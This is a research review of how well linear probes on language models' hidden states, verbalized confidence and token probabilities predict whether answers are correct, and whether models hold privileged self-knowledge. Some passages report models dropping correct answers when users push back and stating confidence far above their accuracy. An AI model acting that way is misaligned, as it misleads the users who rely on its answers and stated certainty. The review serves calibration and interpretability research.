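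The model was right more often in question-anchored cases, which tended to involve well-known subjects, than in answer-anchored cases, which tended to involve obscure ones. So when a model has probably not learned a fact, the probe seems to rely largely on features of the answer itself. The probe may still be right, but its disagreement with the text is then weak evidence that the model has stored the correct fact. Luo and colleagues improved detection by training specialised probes for the two kinds of case and combining them.

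### What happens after the user pushes back

The meaning of a probe's score can change during a conversation, but these comparisons treat it as fixed. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) tracked a probe and three other confidence signals from a model's first answer to its second.

Tran put 200 trivia questions to Qwen2.5 7B and continued each conversation in several ways. The user asked for the answer again, said it was correct, or challenged it and named either a plausible wrong answer or the correct one. In some extra versions, the user only named an answer or only challenged the model's answer.

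The model initially got 119 questions right and 81 wrong. Asking again corrected none of the 81, so a user who suspects a mistake learns little by doing so. Challenging the model and naming the correct answer corrected 65, and naming it without a challenge corrected 57. Naming a wrong answer without a challenge led the model to abandon 77 correct answers. A challenge that named no answer corrected 12 errors but made 71 correct answers wrong. Naming the correct answer therefore did much more to correct errors than challenging the model.

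Tran built the probe by averaging the last layer's hidden states over the answer's tokens and fitting a linear classifier to predict whether the first answer was correct. Tran then applied the classifier to the second answer with its weights fixed. The other signals were verbalized confidence, the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities, and P(True). The table shows the average change in each signal from the first answer to the second, on a scale from 0 to 1.

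| User's second message | Verbalized confidence | Token probability | Probe | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks again | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.01 |
| Agrees | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | 0.00 |
| Challenges, names a wrong answer | −0.17 | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.26 |
| Challenges, names the correct answer | −0.15 | +0.09 | +0.17 | 0.00 |

The four measures didn't move together, as they should have if they all measured the same underlying confidence. When the user only repeated the question, the confidence expressed in the model's text fell, while its token probabilities and probe score rose.

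The rise in the probe's score is a problem for treating it as a measure of truth. When the user asked again, the score rose by 0.38 on the 81 answers that stayed wrong, which accounts for nearly all of the average increase. It also rose by 0.64 on answers that switched from wrong to correct after the user named the correct one. When the user persuaded the model to abandon a correct answer, the score fell by 0.35. Tran concludes that this probe follows the answer the model keeps or adopts more than it follows the truth.

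Part of the rise occurred because Tran tested the probe on its own training questions, where it had separated the right first answers from the wrong ones perfectly. The wrong answers therefore started with scores close to 0, and almost any change in the hidden state would have raised them. Tran repeated the test with probes that had not been trained on the questions they scored. For answers that stayed wrong after the user asked again, scores still rose by 0.32, with an error range of 0.26 to 0.39.

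This check limits how widely the finding applies. Llama 3 8B showed a smaller rise of 0.20 on unseen questions. The result did not hold on unseen questions for Qwen2 7B, Qwen2.5 14B, Mistral 7B or Phi-4, although all four had shown a rise when Tran scored questions from the probe's training data. Tran had also registered two other predictions before the experiment, and both failed, so the result is exploratory. Because Tran didn't alter the hidden states, the experiment can't show whether the feature the probe detects influences the answer.

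For Qwen2.5 7B, one misleading message changed which signal best predicted whether the answer was correct. The next table compares the signals before and after the user challenged the answer and named a wrong one. In this comparison, Tran tested the probe only on questions it hadn't seen in training.

| Signal | AUROC before | AUROC after | Calibration error before | Calibration error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
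| Verbalized confidence | 0.564 | 0.729 | 0.497 | 0.375 |
| Token probability | 0.852 | 0.630 | 0.230 | 0.411 |
| Probe | 0.848 | 0.649 | 0.118 | 0.260 |
| P(True) | 0.852 | 0.862 | 0.220 | 0.203 |

On the first answer, the probe ranked right and wrong answers about as well as token probability and P(True), and it had the best calibration. After the user challenged the answer, the probe's AUROC was well below that of P(True) and also below that of verbalized confidence. A weight $\lambda$ chosen on first answers would therefore give this probe too much influence after a challenge. P(True) and verbalized confidence both come from the model's output, so the output contained a better guide than the probe after the challenge.

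Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found an even larger change in Gemma 3 27B. They trained a linear classifier on the model's hidden state at the answer "Yes" or "No" to basic questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. Some training prompts told the model to give the opposite of the true answer, which helped prevent the classifier from learning only which answer the model was supposed to give.

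Lampinen and colleagues then replayed written conversations as if the model had taken part in them. In one, the model discussed its own consciousness, and in another it described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually claimed to be a god. Throughout both conversations, the classifier rated true answers to questions about basic facts as more factual than false ones. For questions about the subject of the conversation, its ratings reversed, and the false answers scored higher.

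Much the same happened in a conversation about consciousness that Gemma generated. The effect was much weaker when the prompt contained science fiction clearly presented as a story, which suggests that the effect depends on the role the model is playing. Checking a probe on basic facts mid-conversation would not catch this failure, because the probe can still score those facts correctly while reversing the answers on the subject being discussed.

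## Why stated confidence departs from internal estimates of correctness

A model can describe its own confidence, for example by writing "I am 90% sure", while a probe on its hidden states gives the same answer a 55% chance of being right. The two numbers may be conflicting estimates of one quantity, or they may measure different things. For instance, the written number may depend on how firmly the model will stick to its answer.

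Stated confidence can be far too high. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* reports that on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam, the average confidence of the main chat models tested was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy. Either explanation could account for this gap, so it helps to compare rankings as well.

Suppose a model writes 95% whenever its chance of being right is 70%, and 75% whenever the chance is 45%. A conversion table would correct both numbers without changing the order of the answers. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) applies one such conversion, Platt scaling, to verbalized confidence for 22 combinations of model and task, and in every case a higher stated number still gave a higher corrected one. Such recalibration therefore can't repair a poor ranking. If the text and the probe rank answers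 equally well, they may differ only in scale, but if the probe ranks them better, the written number lacks information that the probe can use.

### A forecaster that overstates its chances

Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, studied a version of Qwen3 8B that the company Eternis had trained to forecast news events. A typical question is where a rapper's first court hearing will take place. The model reads a few news articles, reasons in writing, and ends with an answer and a probability. The researchers trained a probe on the hidden states of this reasoning to predict whether each answer would turn out to be right. They repeated the experiment with two general-purpose GLM models.

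| Model | AUROC, probe | AUROC, stated probability | Calibration error, probe | Calibration error, stated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis forecaster | 0.756 | 0.758 | 0.044 | 0.093 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.768 | 0.669 | 0.054 | 0.287 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.783 | 0.691 | 0.102 | 0.255 |

The Eternis model's stated probabilities were nearly right below 50% and too high above it. Forecasts stated at 93% came true 70% of the time, and those stated at 75% came true 44% of the time. But the stated probabilities ranked forecasts as well as the probe did, so the probe was better only in calibration.

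Two estimates can have equal AUROCs, or equal accuracies, and still be wrong on different cases. A second experiment gives more direct evidence that the stated probability and the probe's estimate are linked. Sarfati and colleagues removed one real article from the prompt, or added a misleading one, and measured how the stated probability and a similar probe's estimate changed. The probe's estimate correctly predicted whether the stated probability rose or fell in 84% of 1,792 cases. For this model, the simplest explanation is that both reflect a single quantity, which the text overstates.

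The GLM models don't fit that explanation as well, because their probes also ranked forecasts better. Part of this lead may have come from the written reasoning, which sometimes already contained a draft answer or probability. When the researchers excluded these cases, the lead in AUROC was 0.055 for GLM-4.7-Flash, which was within the margin of error, and 0.110 for GLM-4.5-Air, which was outside it. Forecasting training may explain why the Eternis model's stated probabilities ranked so well. If so, the benefit was limited, because their AUROC was only 0.587 on questions from Al Jazeera.

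### Different directions in the hidden state

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) argue that models represent accuracy and verbalized confidence separately. They tested Llama, Qwen and Mistral models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with three kinds of prompt. The first asked the model only to solve a problem, the second only to rate its confidence that it could, and the third to give a rating and then a solution.

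The linear accuracy probe used the hidden state at the end of the solving prompt to predict how often the model was right in 50 attempts. The confidence probe used the hidden state at the end of the rating prompt to predict the number the model would write. In Qwen2.5 7B, the probes explained up to 55% of the variation in accuracy and 85% of the variation in verbalized confidence on new questions ($R^2$ of 0.55 and 0.85).

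They then compared the two probes' weight vectors using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. The similarity stayed below 0.04 in every layer.

This result alone is weak evidence that there are two separate quantities. In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost any two random directions are nearly at right angles. Probes at right angles can also give identical estimates. If the two numbers in a hidden state $(h_1, h_2)$ are always equal, probes with weights $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ will always agree.

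Miao and Ungar therefore ran a stronger test. They found the ten directions that best predicted accuracy and the ten that best predicted confidence, then used each set to predict the other quantity. Neither set explained more than 5.6% of the variation. In the example with two equal numbers, each probe's direction would have predicted the other's target perfectly. So in this model, whatever determines the written number has little to do with how often the model is right.

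The relationship between confidence and accuracy in the model's hidden states also depends on the prompt. The researchers subtracted the average hidden state for low-confidence cases from the average for high-confidence cases, and did the same for accuracy. The cosine similarity of the two differences reached +0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, but fell as low as −0.63 when a single prompt asked for both a rating and a solution. At −0.63, the hidden states behind high ratings resembled those for problems the model gets wrong.

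Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination" and suggest that solving a problem interferes with assessing confidence. But their combined prompt asks for the rating first, and they read the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the model has written any reasoning. Their result therefore shows that asking for a solution changes how the model represents confidence, not that working through the solution does.

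#### Steering the written number

Miao and Ungar tested whether the confidence direction affects the text by *steering*, which means adding a vector to the hidden state while the model writes. They had the model rate its confidence on the same problems under 11 different instructions, some of which told it to be very cautious. The steering vector was the average difference between the hidden states for high and low ratings of the same problem. Changing the vector's strength moved Llama's average rating on math problems from 18% to 86%. A vector made from math problems also moved ratings on trivia questions, although the effect was small for Qwen.

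They then used the accuracy probe to choose a strength for each problem:

1. The probe predicts the model's accuracy, and a correction fitted on separate problems calibrates the prediction.
2. A curve measured in advance gives the steering strength that produces this number on average.
3. The model writes its rating while the vector is added at that strength.

On math problems, this reduced calibration error from 14.9 to 3.7 percentage points for Llama (a factor of 4.0), from 35.1 to 3.3 for Mistral (10.6) and from 36.0 to 10.7 for Qwen (3.4). The paper, however, describes these reductions as four- to sevenfold.

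The experiment is good evidence that the direction controls the written number, but weaker evidence that steering is a useful way to calibrate a model, because steering makes the model write the probe's estimate of accuracy. Miao and Ungar don't report the probe's calibration error, or the error of ratings corrected without steering, so it's unclear whether steering does better than showing the user the probe's number.

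### Whether the model will stand by its answer

In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) proposes that verbalized confidence is a better predictor of whether the model will stand by its answer than of whether the answer is correct.

In his experiments, a model answers a question and then rates its confidence in the answer. A separate, later prompt asks it to either give a user the answer or say "I don't know". The earlier prompts don't mention this choice. Four models, including GPT-4o and Gemma 4 31B, did this without written reasoning on two sets of multiple-choice questions.

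Verbalized confidence predicted the later decision better than it predicted correctness. For confidence ratings given in words, such as "highly likely", the median difference in AUROC across the eight combinations of model and question set was 0.13, compared with 0.02 for token probability.

This difference could arise even if verbalized confidence were purely an estimate of correctness. If a model withholds every answer it rates below 60%, its ratings perfectly predict which answers it withholds, even if they poorly predict which answers are correct.

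Kumaran therefore removed the part of verbalized confidence that token probability could predict. For example, if answers with a token probability of 80% usually get a rating of 85%, an answer rated 95% has 10 points left over. This remainder predicted the decision (median AUROC 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49). He also removed the part of token probability that verbalized confidence could predict. The remainder of token probability predicted both correctness (0.69) and the decision (0.63).

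An earlier paper, *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, reports that the internal state behind verbalized confidence contains much information beyond token probabilities, and interprets this as a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. But in the models Kumaran tested without written reasoning, the extra information in the ratings didn't help identify correct answers.

In models that reason in writing, ratings again predicted decisions better than they predicted correctness in 15 of 16 combinations. But the test is less decisive for these models, because token probabilities capture less of the evidence for an answer, so subtracting them removes less of the relevant information. In four of the seven combinations where Kumaran could compare the two, ratings predicted correctness better than token probabilities did.

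Another explanation doesn't require a separate quantity. A model that confuses two people with the same name may rate its wrong answer highly and also stand by it. The rating is then a mistaken estimate of correctness, and the same mistake affects the decision. Many such mistakes would produce a remainder that predicts decisions but not correctness. Kumaran accepts that a subjective estimate can count as confidence even if it tracks the truth poorly. His results establish what the ratings predict, but not that the model is estimating something other than its chance of being right.

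He also trained two linear probes on Gemma 4's hidden state just after the answer, before any prompt about withholding it. One predicted whether the model would later withhold the answer, with an AUROC of 0.94, and the other predicted whether the answer was correct, with an AUROC of 0.66. Both probes were trained with labels, so access to labels doesn't explain the difference. Some difference is expected because the model computes its own decision, whereas correctness can depend on facts it never learned.

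In a steering experiment on Gemma 4, Kumaran took the direction that separates high confidence ratings from low ones and removed the part it shared with the corresponding direction for token probability. Pushing the model's hidden state towards low confidence along the remaining direction made the model withhold more answers. This is causal evidence that the part of the representation specific to verbalized confidence can influence what the model does.

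### A circuit behind high ratings

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the *circuit*, or small set of network components and connections, that produces high confidence ratings. They used 3-billion-parameter versions of Qwen and Llama, which answered a question and then rated their confidence from 0 to 99.

The researchers measured a model's tendency to give a high rating by subtracting the average logit of low numbers (0 to 30) from that of high numbers (70 to 99). For questions the model had answered wrongly, they then replaced its answer with the correct one and left the rest of the conversation unchanged. In some cases, this sharply lowered the tendency. They used these cases to estimate how much each connection contributed to the change.

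In a causal test, disabling the 3,000 highest-scoring connections, less than 0.6% of the total, removed 74% to 79% of the tendency to give high ratings. The main components were mostly in the middle and later layers and were largely the same across all three question sets.

A further test on Qwen showed that the circuit doesn't detect whether an answer is true. The researchers replaced the model's wrong answers with the correct answer, a plausible wrong one or an unrelated phrase of similar length. For example, when the model wrongly gave Henry Feilden's occupation as "architect", the replacements were "politician", "priest" and "board game". The model's confidence, measured by the logit difference, fell by about the same amount in each case, with average drops of 8.5 for the correct answer, 7.7 for the plausible wrong one and 8.7 for the unrelated phrase.

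This fits Kumaran's account, in which confidence goes with the answer the model has settled on, and resembles Tran's finding that one model's probe score followed the answer the model kept. But Zhao and colleagues had selected cases in which inserting the correct answer lowered confidence. In other cases it raised confidence, and a search on those cases found a circuit that shared none of the first one's ten main components. The first circuit therefore explains one kind of overconfidence, but it doesn't show how much ratings depend on correctness in other cases.

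### How much of the gap comes from labels

The sceptics' objection that a probe benefits from its training labels also undermines most of the calibration results, because verbalized confidence often matches the probe's calibration when labels are used to improve it too.

Zhao and colleagues reduced Llama's calibration error on the trivia set PopQA from 0.570 to 0.020 by steering the ten main components of their circuit. Platt scaling of the written confidence numbers reduced it to 0.008, and also beat steering in the other three comparisons they report. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly finds that recalibrated verbalized confidence is competitive with a linear probe. In one test of Olmo 3 7B, recalibration reduced the error from 0.322 to 0.038, compared with 0.031 for the probe.

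The ranking results are more robust. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that probes beat verbalized confidence by 0.09 to 0.15 in AUROC on factual recall and logical reasoning. Sarfati and colleagues found a similar advantage on competition math with a model trained to state better-calibrated confidence. Their probe had an AUROC of 0.929, while no output score, including verbalized confidence, exceeded 0.865. However, recalibrated verbalized confidence had a slightly lower calibration error than the probe (0.125 versus 0.143).

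Labels could still explain part of these ranking advantages, since a probe also learns from them which features of the hidden state matter. Two comparisons avoid this problem. The first uses token probabilities, which can rank answers without training. In Kumaran's models without written reasoning, token probabilities predicted correctness with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.53 to 0.65 for ratings in words. Kumaran used labels only to set one adjustable constant for each model and question set. Tran's first-answer results show an even larger gap between token probabilities and ratings in words.

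The second comparison uses a probe with a different training target. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, trained probes on small Qwen2.5 models to predict whether ten sampled answers to a question would disagree. They needed correctness labels only to convert the resulting score into a probability of being right. They compared the probe with verbalized confidence and with the actual agreement among the samples, using the Brier score, which has three parts:

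$$\text{Brier} = \text{reliability} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty}$$

Reliability measures miscalibration, so lower is better. Resolution measures how well a score separates groups of answers with different accuracy. Uncertainty depends only on the overall share of right answers. A score that is the same for every answer has zero resolution. If a model is right 30% of the time and a calibrated score assigns 10% to half its answers and 50% to the other half, the resolution is $0.2^2 = 0.04$.

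| Signal, on the same 842 questions | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | 0.037 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.050 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.070 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

After calibration, verbalized confidence had the lowest calibration error but the worst Brier score, because it stayed close to the overall accuracy of 28%. The probe separated right answers from wrong ones better, even though it did not use correctness labels to choose its features. Agreement among samples, which anyone can measure from the text, did better still, so the advantage isn't unique to hidden states.

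Labels therefore explain much of the difference in scale, but not all of the difference in ranking. In general-purpose models, verbalized confidence often leaves out evidence about correctness that other readouts capture. In Kumaran's experiments, verbalized confidence also contained information about the model's later decision that didn't help predict correctness.

Some verbalized ratings don't measure either quantity reliably. Ghosh and colleagues asked for confidence as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five labels, and as a choice to answer or pass, with a penalty for wrong answers. The three formats ranked questions differently, which suggests that they don't measure one stable quantity. The rank correlation was 0.13 between numbers and labels, 0.25 between labels and choices, and −0.07 between numbers and choices. Of 15,000 numerical ratings, 13,121 were 90 or higher, yet the model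 passed on 27% of the questions it rated that highly. Kumaran's finding about commitment may therefore not extend to small models whose ratings are nearly all close to 100.

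## Whether the classifier reads self-knowledge or question difficulty

A classifier can predict a model's mistakes without detecting anything specific to that model. Almost any language model can give Albert Einstein's year of birth, and most would get a minor wrestler's wrong. A classifier that had only learned to tell famous people from obscure ones would predict the model's errors well, and another model's errors about as well.

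A classifier that reads only question difficulty could still be useful, but its output wouldn't be self-knowledge. A low score would mean that the question is hard, whether or not the model has any internal sign of being wrong. The classifier would also fail on questions where one model differs from the rest, for example because that model's training data covered an unusual subject in depth. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) argues that predicting errors is not enough to show self-awareness, since the prediction may rest on the question's subject or format.

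A model has *privileged knowledge* if its hidden states contain information about its correctness that another model's hidden states, computed from the same question, do not. An accurate self-report isn't enough to show this. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of a model that correctly names its sampling temperature, which controls how randomly it picks tokens. A different model can infer the temperature just as well from the same prompt and text, so the report probably depends on the style of the text.

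### The "do I know this?" head

Kadavath and colleagues recognised the problem in 2022, when they trained their P(IK) head to estimate from a question alone whether the model would answer correctly. After they trained a 52-billion-parameter model on TriviaQA questions, the head had an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia and 0.928 on arithmetic, but only 0.687 on writing Python functions and 0.624 on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems.

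The head also responded to information in the prompt. It estimated an 18% chance that the model knew which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013. When Kadavath and colleagues put a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, the estimate rose to 78%. The head had therefore learned more than a list of hard topics. But the article makes the question easier for any reader, so a head that only measured difficulty would respond the same way.

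To separate the two explanations, they trained heads on two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, which had the same architecture but different training text. They then looked at the trivia questions that only one of the models answered correctly.

| | Only A is right (650 questions) | Only B is right (826 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Average P(IK) from A's head | 0.463 | 0.408 |
| Average P(IK) from B's head | 0.409 | 0.477 |

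Each head gave higher estimates for the questions its own model got right. Difficulty alone can't produce this pattern, because it would affect both heads in the same way. But the differences are only about 6 percentage points, and they may not reflect anything in the models' internal states. Each head was trained on its own model's results, so A's head could have learned, for example, that A is good at questions about sport.

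A second experiment removed this advantage by training both models on the same results. Starting from A or B made almost no difference when predicting A's correctness (AUROC of 0.8633 and 0.8631, respectively), but starting from B worked better when predicting B's (0.8717 against 0.8460). Kadavath and colleagues call this mixed but encouraging.

B might simply be the better model to start from. Averaging the two advantages of self-prediction allows for this, because any general superiority of B raises one of them and lowers the other by the same amount:

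$$\frac{(0.8633 - 0.8631) + (0.8717 - 0.8460)}{2} \approx 0.013$$

So the evidence from 2022 was compatible with a little self-knowledge on top of a lot of question difficulty.

### Predicting success before the answer

In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, without changing their weights. They took the hidden state at the last token of each question, before the model began its answer. Like Armstrong and colleagues, they scored these states along a direction, in this case the difference between the average states for questions the model later answered correctly and incorrectly.

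They found the direction using only TriviaQA, then applied it to other subjects. For comparison, they asked each model to state its confidence and trained a classifier on question embeddings, which are vectors that a separate OpenAI model computes from the question's text. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the six models.

| Test questions | Direction in hidden states | Question embeddings | Verbalized confidence |
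|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Countries of cities | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Simple sums | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| GSM8K | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

On TriviaQA, the embeddings did better than the direction for five of the six models, though they contain nothing about the model that answers. The direction did better on new kinds of factual question, which suggests that it depends less on cues peculiar to TriviaQA. Finding the direction with only 160 examples already gave robust results.

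Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the hidden states contain a signal of the model's own competence. Their comparison with an embedding model doesn't establish this, because an embedding model may represent difficulty less well than another chat model would. For one Mistral model, the correct answers with the highest scores were the birth years of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. A direction that tracked how familiar a name is to language models in general would give the same result.

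The direction transferred to sums such as 5 plus 2 but was close to chance on GSM8K, whose problems take several steps. Hidden states can still contain signs of success at mathematics. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained probes on mathematics directly and got AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.85, depending on the model and how it produced its answers. The probes became less accurate as the model reasoned for longer. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model, the share of problems solved rose from 86.6% to 92.0% between the low and high reasoning settings, while the AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. This may be because a longer solution leaves more of the outcome to be decided after the question ends.

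Lugoloobi and colleagues also used about 4,000 competition problems with difficulty ratings based on students' results. Linear probes predicted these human ratings much better (rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87) than they predicted how often the model succeeded (0.40 to 0.64). Still, a probe trained on the model's results predicted the model's failures better than the human ratings did, and the researchers conclude that models encode how hard a problem is for them, as distinct from how hard it is for people. But some problems may be easy for students and hard for most language models, so a second model is needed to test whether the encoded difficulty is specific to one model.

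### Reading one model through another

*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison with Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. Each model in turn was the target, meaning the probes had to predict whether its answers were correct.

1. The target answers every question, and the researchers label each answer right or wrong.
2. The target and the other models read the question. The researchers save the hidden states at its last token, from every fifth layer.
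3. They train one probe on the target's hidden states and a separate probe on each other model's hidden states. Every probe learns to predict whether the *target* is right.
4. They compare the probes' AUROCs, averaged over the layers.

All the probes are trained on the same labels, so they can all learn that the target is weak at a subject such as history. Only the probe on the target's own states can use information about how the target processed a particular question. The outside models also included an 8-billion-parameter embedding model.

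The questions came from three factual sets (TriviaQA, Mintaka and HotpotQA) and two math sets (MATH and GSM1K). On the full test sets, a model's own states gave no clear advantage. For Llama and Qwen, the probe on the model's own states scored between 0.012 below and 0.002 above the best outside probe on factual questions. Gemma's own states led by about 0.02, but they were usually also the best outside predictor of the other models' correctness, so the lead could reflect better representations of questions in general.

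Ashuach and colleagues suspected that agreement between the models was hiding an effect. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions, so anything that indicates whether one will succeed usually indicates whether the other will too.

This can hide private information. Suppose models A and B agree on 800 of 1,000 questions, and two probes predict whether A is right, one from A's states and the other from B's. B's states represent question difficulty slightly better, but only A's contain any information about where A differs from B.

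| Correct predictions about A | Probe on A's states | Probe on B's states |
|---|---|---|
| 800 questions where A and B agree | 600 (75%) | 616 (77%) |
| 200 questions where they differ | 110 (55%) | 100 (50%) |
| All 1,000 questions | 710 (71.0%) | 716 (71.6%) |

Across all the questions, B's states appear to predict A's success better than A's own states do. Private information gives A's states 10 more correct predictions, but B's states gain 16 because they reflect question difficulty more accurately.

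Ashuach and colleagues therefore kept the probes they had trained on all questions, but scored them only on those where one model was right and the other wrong. The target's own states now predicted factual correctness better in all nine combinations of model and dataset, and every difference was statistically significant. The researchers summarise the advantage as about 5%. This figure is the share of the distance to a perfect score that the target's own states close:

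$$\frac{\text{AUROC}_{\text{own}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{outside}}}{1 - \text{AUROC}_{\text{outside}}}$$

The raw differences in AUROC were only 0.015 to 0.034. These differences and the published percentages imply that the probes on the models' own states scored about 0.50 to 0.57 on these questions, and the best outside probes about 0.48 to 0.56. The advantage is consistent, but even a model's own states hardly predict which of these questions it will get right. Choosing the best layer instead of averaging raised the largest difference to 0.081, for Gemma on TriviaQA, but the probe on Gemma's own states still had an AUROC of only about 0.56.

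The advantage may also overstate how much a model's own states contribute. In the example, the outside probe is trained on all 1,000 questions and learns to treat signs in B's states that B will succeed as evidence that A will too. Those signs are misleading on the 200 questions where the models differ, because A fails whenever B succeeds. The outside probe can therefore fall below chance, which widens the gap. The result still requires hidden states to contain something specific to the model that computed them, but part of the gap may come from B's private information rather than A's.

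The advantage didn't appear in mathematics. On MATH, where each pair of models differed on at least 2,500 problems, a probe on the target's own states scored 0.004 to 0.011 below the best outside probe. GSM1K showed no consistent advantage either, but it is weaker evidence because each pair differed on only 142 to 216 problems. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that success at mathematics depends on a problem's structure, which any model can detect, while success at trivia depends on what each model has memorised.

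Two further results fit this explanation. On factual questions, the advantage was near zero in the early layers, became reliable around layers 10 to 15, and kept growing after that, as it would if it came from retrieving stored facts. When the researchers reduced each question to a list of its names and nouns, probes on the target's states kept 54% to 75% of their above-chance performance on the factual sets. The probes therefore seem to detect mostly how familiar the subjects are.

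### Recall and truth

In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling stored associations, not whether the result is true. In their example, Barack Obama's name often occurs near "Chicago" in training text, so a model can complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", although he was born in Honolulu. The same association would help the model answer where he lived before he became president.

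They gave Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B about 12,300 prompts of this kind and sorted the wrong answers into two groups. For each wrong answer, they blocked the model's attention to the subject's name and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they called the error *associated*, meaning that it depended on something the model had learned about the subject. The rest were *unassociated*, such as a guess at the birthplace of someone the model has no information about. Of Llama's 8,787 errors, 1,406 were associated.

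Detectors worked well on only one of these groups. The table gives AUROCs for telling each kind of error from correct answers.

| Signal | Llama, unassociated | Llama, associated | Mistral, unassociated | Mistral, associated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token's hidden state | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| Token probability | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.52 |

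Associated errors resemble correct answers partly because Cheang and colleagues selected errors that depended strongly on the subject. But interventions they had not used for sorting, such as corrupting the hidden states of the subject's name, also affected both groups similarly. An AUROC of 0.69 is still better than chance, so the hidden states may contain a weak trace of the error.

The page views contain no information about the model, yet they identify Llama's unassociated errors almost as well as the probe does. Much of the probe's success on these errors may therefore come from the subject's fame rather than from self-knowledge. Fame doesn't help identify associated errors, which are most common for well-known subjects. Associated errors made up 14% of answers about the most-viewed subjects and 1% of answers about the least-viewed.

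These results limit what the private signal in *Masked by Consensus* could mean. If the signal comes from retrieving memories, it indicates that this model has stored something about the subject. A model that has stored a misleading association could get a high score and still answer incorrectly.

### Two answers to one question

Kirin controlled for difficulty more directly than a comparison between models does, by comparing a right and a wrong response to the same question. His model is *looped*, meaning it runs its 48 layers four times for every token, so each pass refines the hidden state from the previous one. His probe read the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning on logic puzzles.

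Much of the probe's success across different puzzles could come from differences in their difficulty. On the first set, the lengths of the required proof and the prompt alone gave an AUROC of 0.686, compared with 0.758 for the probe.

Difficulty is the same for two responses to one puzzle, so a classifier that detects only difficulty would be right half the time. The probe was right on 74% of 73 held-out pairs, which means it detected something about the particular attempt.

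The probe may have recognised that the model was about to answer too early, without detecting any flaw in the logic. In a larger group of 237 pairs, the wrong response stated its answer first in 185. The probe favoured the right response in 76% of those 185 pairs, but in only 52% of the rest.

The information can also be recovered from the text alone. DeBERTa, a separate language model that Kirin fine-tuned to read the same 48 tokens as text, scored 0.719 on the held-out pairs, close to the probe's 0.740. The finding is also narrow. The probe favoured the right response in 53% of pairs on GSM8K and 57% on another version of the looped model, and neither result was distinguishable from chance. Kirin's attempts to use such signals to improve the model's answers all failed, and he stresses that there is no evidence that the model itself uses the information.

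### Whether the text can express it

The self-knowledge left after these controls is a faint sign, on factual questions, of whether this particular model is recalling something about the subject. Models do sometimes express a lack of recall in text. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that some models wrote "I don't know" even though the prompt called for an answer. These questions scored even lower along the direction than the ones the models answered wrongly.

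Training can make this more common. Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to refuse questions that had led to unassociated errors and to keep its correct answers. On new questions, it refused 82% of those that had led to unassociated errors. It also refused 29.5% of those it had previously answered correctly and 28% of those that had led to associated errors, so its refusals did not distinguish associated errors from correct answers. When it was trained to refuse questions that had led to associated errors instead, it refused only 33% of such questions.

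A refusal may still depend on how obscure the subject is, which any model could judge. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (*Generalized Correctness Models*, 2025) tested whether a model's output can express knowledge about itself that other models lack. They trained Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3 70B to write "yes" or "no" when asked whether a named model would answer an MMLU exam question correctly, and used the probability of "yes" as the score. Each model learned to predict its own correctness and the other's without seeing an answer.

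| AUROC for predicting | Qwen as predictor | Llama as predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen's correctness | 0.763 | 0.732 |
| Llama's correctness | 0.753 | 0.747 |

Qwen predicted Llama's correctness slightly better than Llama did. The average advantage of self-prediction across the two models, calculated as for the 2022 head, is about 0.01, which is too small to interpret without margins of error. When the predictors could also see the answer, Qwen's lead in judging Llama widened, with Qwen scoring 0.875 and Llama 0.788. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge of the subjects, which helps it recognise a wrong answer regardless of which model wrote it.

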